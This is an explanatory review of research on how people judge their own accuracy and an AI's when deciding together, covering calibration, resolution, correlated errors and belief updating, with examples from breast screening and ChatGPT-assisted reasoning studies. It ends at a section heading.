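# How well people judge their own accuracy and an AI's when deciding together

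## What must a person judge when an AI gives a different answer?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies an answer and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way with software that reads scans, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot a factual question and decides whether to believe the reply. If the person had already reached the same answer, they have little left to decide. If the answers differ, they have to judge which is more likely to be right by estimating both the AI's accuracy and their own. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied both estimates, mostly in controlled experiments.

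In the British breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and arbitrators settle disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google, using old mammograms from 45,602 women, and had pairs of readers arbitrate. These arbitrators were often right to overrule the AI, and arbitration raised the share of cancer-free women whom the programme would not recall from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer at the time or whose cancer was found during the 39 months of follow-up. The AI was not fully right in all of these cases, since it had missed the tumour's location in 36 of the 84 where experts had marked it.

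Such disagreements may become more common as AI takes over readings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed first readings of mammograms from 220 women. The radiologists agreed with a colleague's reading 93% of the time and with an AI's 80%.

Suppose a radiologist answers "no cancer" for one woman and the AI answers "cancer". The radiologist has to compare two probabilities. *Self-confidence* is the probability they give to their own answer being correct, and *perceived AI accuracy* is the probability they give to the AI's answer being correct. Both are beliefs, and either may differ from the actual probability of being correct, which *Who Should I Trust* (2023) calls human or AI "correctness likelihood".

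In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when a participant's answer conflicted with the AI's, each extra point of confidence the participant had before seeing the AI's answer went with 42% lower odds of adopting it.

### Stated confidence, average accuracy and the case at hand

*AI confidence* is the probability of being correct that an AI attaches to its own answer. It can differ from a person's estimate of the same probability. A screen might show "80%" while the person looking at it, who has seen the system fail, believes 60%. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied this gap by having participants work with an AI whose confidence scores were standard, too high, too low or reversed. Participants weren't told which, so they had to learn from experience what the scores meant. In all four versions, an ideal observer could have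 told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. Someone who took the scores at face value would do well with the standard version and very badly with the reversed one.

Perceived AI accuracy can also refer to an average or to a single case, and the decision depends on the single case. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of clear scans, which make up two thirds of the total, and on 50% of murky ones, for an average of 80%. A radiologist who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should follow the AI on clear scans and their own judgment on murky ones. The radiologist would then be right on about 87% of scans, compared with 80% from always following the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the same point about benchmark scores, which don't show users how reliable an individual prediction is. People have to judge that from signals attached to the case, such as a confidence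 score, and from what they know of the system.

Knowing an AI's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will use that information. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but got only 49.8% of answers right after seeing its predictions.

### Calibration and resolution

A probability judgment can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a calibrated judge is 80% confident in each of many answers, 80% of them are correct. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Some papers call it metacognitive sensitivity or discrimination.

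*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measures the miscalibration of human self-confidence with the *expected calibration error*, a common measure. Answers are sorted into bins by stated confidence. The error is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, so it is zero when the two match in every bin.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that calibration always depends on how one groups the cases. If the AI in the scan example attached 80% confidence to every answer, it would be calibrated over all scans but badly miscalibrated on the murky ones. A judge who states the overall success rate every time is calibrated across all cases but gives no help in telling one case from another.

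Li and Steyvers measure resolution with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

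The Brier score covers both qualities at once. For each answer, take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out as

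$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

$$= \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2 \;+\; \bar f(1-\bar f)$$

Here $P_k$ is one of the probabilities that the judge states, $n_k$ is the number of answers (out of $N$) that receive it, $f_k$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\bar f$ is the share of all $N$ answers that are right. Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so zero is best. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the judge is right.

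Suppose a person gives 20 answers, stating 90% confidence in ten of them and 60% in the other ten. They get 7 of the first ten right and 5 of the second, so their overall accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

- Reliability is ½(0.7 − 0.9)² + ½(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.025.
- Resolution is ½(0.7 − 0.6)² + ½(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.010.
- Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240.

The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. The expected calibration error is 0.15, and the AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.60. This person's confidence is somewhat informative, since they do better when they feel surer. Yet they would have scored slightly better, 0.240, by saying 60% every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general condition that forecasts beat always forecasting the average rate only if resolution exceeds reliability. Had the same person said 70% and 50% instead of 90%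 and 60%, the reliability term would have dropped to zero and the score to 0.230.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives an example of the opposite combination, excellent resolution with poor calibration. A person is right on 60% of general-knowledge questions, and states 90% confidence on every question they get right and 80% on every one they get wrong. Anyone who knew this pattern could separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. But the reliability term and the Brier score are both 0.262, which is again a worse score than the person would get by always stating 60%. By Murphy's formula, the resolution is already at its maximum, because it depends on how often answers are right at each rating and not on the ratings' numerical values. More varied ratings therefore would not raise it further, as Fleming and Lau suggest they would.

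For the same reason, the resolution term does not depend on direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of forecasts that are exactly backwards, which have the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability. The AUC does depend on direction, and would be zero for these forecasts.

Relabelling the numbers can fix calibration after the fact, as in the switch to 70% and 50% above, but it can't create a distinction that the judge never made.

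### The rule for a yes-or-no disagreement

In the radiologist example, suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the radiologist 70%, and that a mistake by one doesn't change the other's chance of being wrong. In 100 such cases, both are right in 56 (0.8 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 6 (0.2 × 0.3). Only the AI is right in 24, and only the radiologist is right in 14. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so they disagree in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those, or 63%.

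In general, with $a$ for the AI's chance of being right and $p$ for the person's, the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement are

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p(1-a)} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{p/(1-p)}$$

These are the AI's odds divided by the person's. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1 and a 70% chance is odds of 2.33 to 1. Dividing 4 by 2.33 gives odds of 1.71 to 1, or a 63% chance. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 1.39 at 80%. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add when they agree and subtract when they conflict.

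The rule is a special case of a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains that the best way to combine independent experts of known accuracy on a yes-or-no question is a vote in which each expert's weight is their log-odds of being correct. People rarely know those accuracies, so *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who apply the rule with the accuracies they perceive. Anyone weighing an AI's answer against their own also has to rely on perceived accuracies.

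Misjudging one's own accuracy or the AI's can reverse the choice. If the radiologist who is right 70% of the time feels 90% sure, the rule gives the AI a 31% chance of being right, so the radiologist overrules it, even though its real chance is still 63%. Such mistakes can make people follow the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss) or in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with only two sources, a weighted vote reduces to following the more accurate one, so the pair is exactly as accurate as its better member. In the example, following the AI every time gives 56 + 24 = 80 right answers, the same as the AI alone. A second opinion therefore improves the choice only if the source that seems more likely to be right varies from case to case, which requires the person's or the AI's confidence to have resolution.

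Li and Steyvers describe a switch-point, the level of AI confidence at which the AI's actual accuracy equals the person's. The person should take the AI's answer only when its confidence is above that level. Their formula shows that better resolution, measured here by AUC, can outweigh lower accuracy. For a calibrated person who is always 70% sure, the best policy yields about 80% correct decisions with an AI that has 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60, and about 83% with an AI that has 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85.

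The 63% also rests on the assumption that "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. In screening, "no" is far more likely, and Sossavi and colleagues use a cancer rate of 0.6% for the screened population. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 70%, both among women with cancer and among women without it. When the AI answers "cancer" and the radiologist answers "no cancer", the odds of 1.71 have to be multiplied by the prior odds of 0.006 to 0.994, so the AI is right about 1% of the time. When the answers are reversed, the AI is right more than 99% of the time. Across all disagreements the AI is still right 63% of the time, but that figure is far from its accuracy in either kind of disagreement.

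The more probable answer isn't always the one to act on. Only about one in five women recalled for further tests in the AI arm of Warren and colleagues' study had cancer. Screening programmes accept that ratio because missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail is that a person's errors and an AI's are independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of mammography, where AI also has difficulty with the lesions that radiologists find difficult. On 999 images from a test of spotting synthetic legal evidence, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people's correctness and that of any single AI model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means being right and wrong on the same images. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI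 Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 on a different set of tasks. Both studies found higher correlations between AI models, at 0.66 to 0.84 on the legal evidence images and 0.60 on the other tasks.

The table shows what such correlations do to the running example, with the AI still right 80% of the time and the person 70%.

| Correlation of errors | Disagreements per 100 cases | AI right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
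|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 63% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 23 | 71% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 81% | 80% |

When a person and an AI tend to make the same errors, the more accurate of the two is still the better choice. They disagree less often, and when they do, the more accurate one is right in a larger share of cases. The cases in which only the less accurate one is right fall from 14 in 100 when errors are independent to about 7 at a correlation of 0.4, and to 3 at 0.6. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes the same limit for combined predictions. The more the person's and the AI's predictions correlate, the closer the two must be in accuracy for the combination to beat either a pair of people or a pair of AIs.

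Part of the correlation arises because some cases are harder than others. If both probabilities already reflect how hard the present case is, that part doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining correlation, which arises when the same feature misleads both the person and the AI, is more troublesome.

People who ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI's go most obviously wrong when the AI agrees with them. They treat its answer as independent confirmation, which in the example would give the shared answer a 90% chance of being right, when at a correlation of 0.4 the chance is 83%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treat AI predictions as statistically independent of their own information. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*,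 shows that this neglect can make people less accurate as the AI gets more capable, because they count the evidence they share with it twice.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether comparing confidence helps to choose between a person's answer and an AI's. They used 1,586 questions, on tasks from reading comprehension to spotting deception, and calibrated the confidence of human raters and of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. One of their methods took whichever answer had the higher confidence. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. There was little to gain, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. The method could seldom find those questions, because the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

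## How well do people judge their own accuracy?

Comparing confidence helps only if the person's confidence is a fair guide to their accuracy. Psychologists had studied this for decades before people could consult an AI. They usually ask people many questions, have them say after each answer how likely it is to be right, and compare their average confidence with the share of answers they got right. People who are 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

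### What was known before AI assistance

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides a recent example, using 30 two-choice questions meant to be hard. People answering alone got 47% right, slightly worse than coin flipping, but their average confidence was 64.3%.

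Part of the effect comes from how researchers choose their questions. On one of those 30 questions, only 19% of people were right. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so something about the question must have misled them, and people who have been misled don't feel unsure. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities is larger, drawing the questions at random instead of picking them, and average overconfidence almost vanished.

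Another part would arise even in people with no tendency to flatter themselves. Suppose someone usually gets 70% on quizzes and has only a rough sense of how today's quiz is going. On a hard quiz where they get 50%, they notice the difficulty and guess 60%. On an easy one where they get 90%, they guess 80%. They overestimate the first score and underestimate the second because a sensible guess from weak evidence stays close to their usual score. Don Moore and Paul Healy used this reasoning in 2008 to explain why people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks yet believe they did worse than others. People know even less about others' scores than about their own, so their guesses about others stay even closer to the usual result.

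Gigerenzer and his colleagues also asked people, after a batch of questions, how many they had got right. Those estimates were close to the truth or a little low, even when the same people had been overconfident about the individual answers. People probably judge a single answer by the reasons that come to mind in its favour, whereas they can estimate a total from how they usually do on such tests. A radiologist deciding whether to overrule an AI on one scan has to judge how likely a single answer is to be right.

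The best-known finding about how people estimate their total scores is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts the original 1999 result: students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 percentile points too high. Some researchers think the effect is at least partly a statistical artefact. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom quarter includes many people who were unlucky, and their self-estimates will look inflated if they don't account for that bad luck.

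Experts vary a great deal in how well they judge their own accuracy. In 1977 Murphy and Robert Winkler found that weather forecasters' probabilities of rain very closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters state such probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained, while doctors rarely get feedback that quick or clear. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians written cases to diagnose. The physicians were right on 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale.

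### Who gains from an AI's help

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested whether people who judge their own accuracy well make better use of an AI. *Management Science* has since published the study. The main figures in the publisher's news release, INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), match those in the 2024 working paper.

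The researchers asked 732 people online to estimate, for each of 160 photographs, the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Half of the people pictured were. To keep the task hard but fair, the photographs showed only people aged 16 to 19 or 23 to 26. Participants could win a $5 bonus, and giving honest probabilities gave them the best chance of winning it. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's probability alongside half of the photographs, while the other 239 worked alone. The AI was calibrated, and its accuracy would have put it in the top 6% of people working alone. Participants who saw its probabilities knew that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

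Everyone judged 80 of the photographs without help, and Caplin and colleagues used these to measure each person's skills. *Ability* was the share of photographs on which the person's probability fell on the correct side of 50%. *Confidence* was the probability they gave to the side they favoured, so someone who put a 30% chance on "over 21" was 70% confident in "under 21". Calibration was then

$$C = -\,\bigl|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{share right}\,\bigr|$$

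which is zero at best and falls as the gap widens in either direction. This is a coarse measure, because overconfidence on some photographs can cancel out underconfidence on others. The main results did hold up, however, when the researchers switched to other measures of calibration and ability.

Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points. The group that never saw the AI was right 65.5% of the time. The AI's help raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but 68% of the people who had it did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time.

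Among people of equal ability, each standard deviation of better calibration added about 1.4 percentage points to the gain, a fifth of the average gain. Each standard deviation of higher ability reduced the gain by about 2.2 points, because more able people had less to learn from the AI. The table shows the gains these estimates imply for people one standard deviation above or below average in calibration and ability.

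| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| High ability | 5.4 | 2.7 |

People who are bad at the task and know it gain the most from working with an AI, presumably because they let it overrule them. Consistent with this, more confident participants did worse mainly on photographs the AI got right, while less confident participants did worse mainly on those it got wrong.

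Caplin and colleagues assigned the AI at random, but they could only measure people's calibration, not assign it. The well-calibrated people may have differed in some other way that helped them, such as being comfortable with percentages, which would be useful when an AI displays one. Abstract reasoning seems unlikely to be the explanation, because adding participants' scores on a test of it barely changed the estimate. Calibration also doesn't seem to stand in for some unmeasured talent at guessing ages, because it had almost no relation to accuracy among people who never saw the AI, once ability was held fixed.

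Measurement error could also create a false link between calibration and gains. With 80 photographs, luck alone typically moves a person's score by about 5 points either way, and an unlucky person looks both less able and more overconfident than they are. Caplin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a statistical method designed to correct for this error. The estimated effect of calibration was larger, though less precise, and remained statistically significant.

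The study gives good reason to expect that, of two equally able people, the better-calibrated one will gain more from an AI. It can't show that improving someone's calibration would increase their gain. Testing that would require an experiment that trains some people and not others. The study also leaves open how much of the shortfall comes from people misjudging the AI rather than themselves, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky examined in a fact-checking experiment.

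The same gap matters for the study's most quoted result, a simulation of inequality. Caplin and colleagues used their equation to predict each person's accuracy and calculated the interquartile range, the difference in predicted accuracy between the people one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. They then set everyone's calibration to perfect and predicted accuracy again.

| | Without AI | With AI |
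|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

AI help alone narrows the range by 34%, and AI help with perfect calibration narrows it by 61%. Perfect calibration without an AI barely narrows it, because knowing how good you are at guessing ages doesn't make you better at it. Calibration matters when people have an AI because the low-ability people, who have the most to gain, are also among the worst calibrated. But the 2.30 figure assumes that a person who became perfectly calibrated would start using the AI as well as similar people who were well calibrated all along, and nobody in the experiment went through that change.

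### Judging work done with an AI

Caplin and colleagues measured how well people judged the answers they gave alone. People who have just used an AI often have to judge the joint result instead. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. They had to send it at least one message per question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without help in an earlier study averaged 9.45.

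A second study added an unaided group and told everyone that accurate estimates of their own score would earn them extra money.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Unaided (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

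In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost four questions whether or not they used ChatGPT, with no clear difference in bias between the groups. The paper's title and abstract give the impression that AI makes self-assessment worse, and the first study did find about twice as much bias among ChatGPT users as in an earlier unaided sample. But that sample came from a different study, so the second study's own comparison is better. Its weakness is that the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people in the unaided group and only 5 of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

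Confidence in single answers shows the opposite pattern. When the table's figures are combined, unaided people were about 75% confident and 49% right, a gap of roughly 27 points. People with ChatGPT were about 85% confident and 67% right, a gap of 18. The hard-easy effect would predict this, because the questions were harder without help. These gaps treat the confidence slider's numbers as probabilities, which is a stretch because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain". Unaided people were also less overconfident about their total than about single answers, which fits Gigerenzer's finding. In the ChatGPT group, the two gaps were about the same size.

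Fernandes and colleagues also reported that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with AI. This isn't obvious from the raw averages. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 right and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 and estimated 17.7. To separate a bias that everyone shares from one that falls mainly on weak performers, the researchers modelled the chance of success that a person perceives as

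$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the person's skill, $b$ is the shared bias, $\sigma$ is the noise in self-assessment, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative normal distribution) converts the result into a probability. If $\sigma$ is 1, everyone's self-assessment is shifted by the same amount on the skill scale. If it is larger, estimates bunch towards the middle and weak performers overestimate more. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 1.78 for the earlier unaided sample and 1.01 for ChatGPT users. In the second study it was 1.53 and 1.13.

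One possible explanation is that most participants submitted such similar work that there was little difference in skill left for them to misjudge. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer, and scores clustered around 14. Fernandes and colleagues raise the possibility that AI made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how well they had done.

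In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers found overestimation again with newer models. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten questions of the same type, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly five. People who saw only the AI's answers got 6.2 right on average and thought they had got 7.9. Those who also saw a summary of the AI's reasoning got 6.1 and thought they had got 8.1. A third group, who saw a smaller model's full reasoning before its answer, got 5.5 and thought they had got 7.9. Estimated and actual scores were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.10 or less. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.29 to 0.34. Participants would have scored better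 on average by stating 50% confidence every time, which gives 0.25.

The follow-up had no unaided group, so it can't show whether AI adds to overestimation. The choice of questions also makes overestimation likely. The AI gets five of the ten questions wrong, so anyone who expects it to do as well as it normally does on questions like these will overestimate its accuracy.

Expectations of the AI matter because a joint score is partly the AI's score. If a person adopts the AI's answer on a share $r$ of questions and keeps their own on the rest, then

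$$\text{joint accuracy} = r \times (\text{AI's accuracy where adopted}) + (1-r) \times (\text{own accuracy where kept})$$

When people copy nearly all of an AI's answers, their estimate of the joint score is mostly an estimate of the AI's accuracy. In the first ChatGPT study, participants thought that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, about four too many, and that they would have got 11.6 without it. The 17.7 figure is slightly uncertain because the spread of the answers shows that some people must have entered numbers above 20. However, two of the four performance groups show no sign of such entries, and they averaged 17.7 and 18.0. Participants' estimate of the joint score, 16.5, was much closer to their estimate for ChatGPT than to their estimate for themselves. Much of the overestimate may therefore come from misjudging the AI, which better knowledge of one's own ability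 wouldn't correct.

People working alone can also notice when they are struggling, which gives them a sign that they may be wrong. With an AI, a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, and someone who hasn't done the work has little to check it against. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant that, for some of them, began giving wrong answers in the last round without warning. Among those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, while confidence stayed about the same. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people access to an AI that was wrong about half the time, and confidence rose by 11.7 points, according to an account by Shimabukuro (2026).

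AI help can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) varied how much of a diagnostic task people could hand over. Unaided people were the best calibrated. Those who got help with the judgment became overconfident, and those who got help with both remembering the information and judging it became underconfident.

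The ChatGPT users in the second study believed they had answered about 86% of the questions correctly. People without AI answered 49% of the same questions correctly, and ChatGPT about 68%. A user who took the 86% as a measure of their own ability, rather than of their joint score with ChatGPT, would overrule ChatGPT in disagreements when they should usually defer to it.

Studies of learning give mixed evidence on whether people make this mistake. Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, found that students who had an AI throughout their statistics practice predicted lower scores on a later test without it than students who never had it. Ballotti had expected students who practised with the AI to overrate how they would do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people underestimated their score on a six-item final test by 0.5 items if they had worked with an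 AI and by 0.9 if they hadn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) did find a mismatch between confidence and performance among computer science students. Compared with one of the two other kinds of support, generative AI gave them a larger boost in confidence about what they had learned, but it led to the worst quiz results of the three.

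## How well do people judge an AI's accuracy?

A user may have to judge an AI's overall accuracy, how far to believe its stated confidence, and whether a particular answer is wrong. People can be good at one of these and bad at another. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, people misjudged overall accuracy, overestimating ChatGPT's own score by about four questions out of 20.

### Judging a language model by what it writes

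Chatbots usually display no confidence score, so users can judge an answer's accuracy only by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. A language model computes probabilities that can serve as a confidence score. On a multiple-choice question, it assigns one to each option. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

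The first experiment had 122 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions that ranged in level from high school to professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

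Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence separated them much better. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that readers' estimates matched the models' actual accuracy much less closely than the models' confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mainly because readers gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong.

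UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, announced that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The researchers picked questions to spread the models' confidence roughly evenly from low to high, so the models were unsure about many of them. As in Fernandes and colleagues' follow-up, this choice of questions made overestimation likely. The objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because lowering all of a reader's estimates by the same amount wouldn't change the AUC.

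A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The researchers had each model say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its actual confidence. Readers thought an answer was least likely to be right when the model said "not sure" and most likely when it said "sure". They also gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

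Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where the two happened to match, such as an answer worded "not sure" when the model had low confidence. Both gaps narrowed in these cases, though readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. The simulation could understate the benefit, because no participant used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout, and people might learn to take such an assistant's hedges more seriously.

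Better estimates didn't lead to better answers, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Picking at random from the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants did better than chance but worse than the model. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise their accuracy, since a person who correctly doubts the model's answer still has to find the right one among the other three.

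Even someone who could read a model's internal confidence perfectly would miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 paper on models' knowledge of their own errors, cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's example, a developer who wanted to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

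### Learning from an AI's record

People who use an AI repeatedly can also judge it by its results. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten questions in each of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The same AI assistant helped with all three, giving answers the researchers had scripted. It was right on three of the ten grammar questions, six of the travel questions and nine of the picture questions. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

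For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Their estimates carried over from one task to the next. People who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, because a person who knows little about an AI could reasonably become a bit more doubtful about its travel planning after it fails at grammar.

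The 3 to 4 points probably also overstate the effect of experience, because some people are more optimistic about AI in every task. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison uses only two transitions per person and tends to underestimate the carry-over. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high estimate will tend to finish it with a high one too, so their next starting estimate will look like a drop.

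The AI's scripted accuracy offers a cleaner test because the task order was random. By the researchers' estimate, an AI that had been right on nine questions instead of three raised people's starting estimate in the next task by about 5 points. General attitudes predicted larger differences. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher.

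Within each task, the researchers compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If a person starts with an estimate $p_0$ and then sees $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the rule gives

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the initial belief, expressed as a number of answers the person might already have seen. To find $S$, the researchers asked people before each task how their estimate would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

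Suppose someone first estimates the AI's accuracy at 70%, with an $S$ of 10, and the AI then gets three of ten questions right. Their estimate should fall to (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. Participants' estimates moved about half as far as the rule required, which in this example would leave the person at 60%. Since $S$ came from people's own predictions, they reacted about half as strongly as they had said they would.

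### Not updating, or updating too little

That average, half the change required, combines estimates that didn't change with estimates that changed by almost the full amount. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates were the same as the one before. The rest moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required.

So people usually left their estimate unchanged after feedback. The 95% figure makes them look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out the unchanged estimates, which were the weakest reactions. People may also have changed their belief without changing their estimate, since someone whose belief slips from 70% to 67% may not bother to move the slider.

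People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. General trust in automation and knowledge of AI didn't clearly predict who kept the same estimate throughout a task.

People who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1, which is still large given that people saw after every question whether the AI had been right. Anyone who had kept count and reported the AI's share of right answers would have ended with no error.

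### From beliefs to reliance

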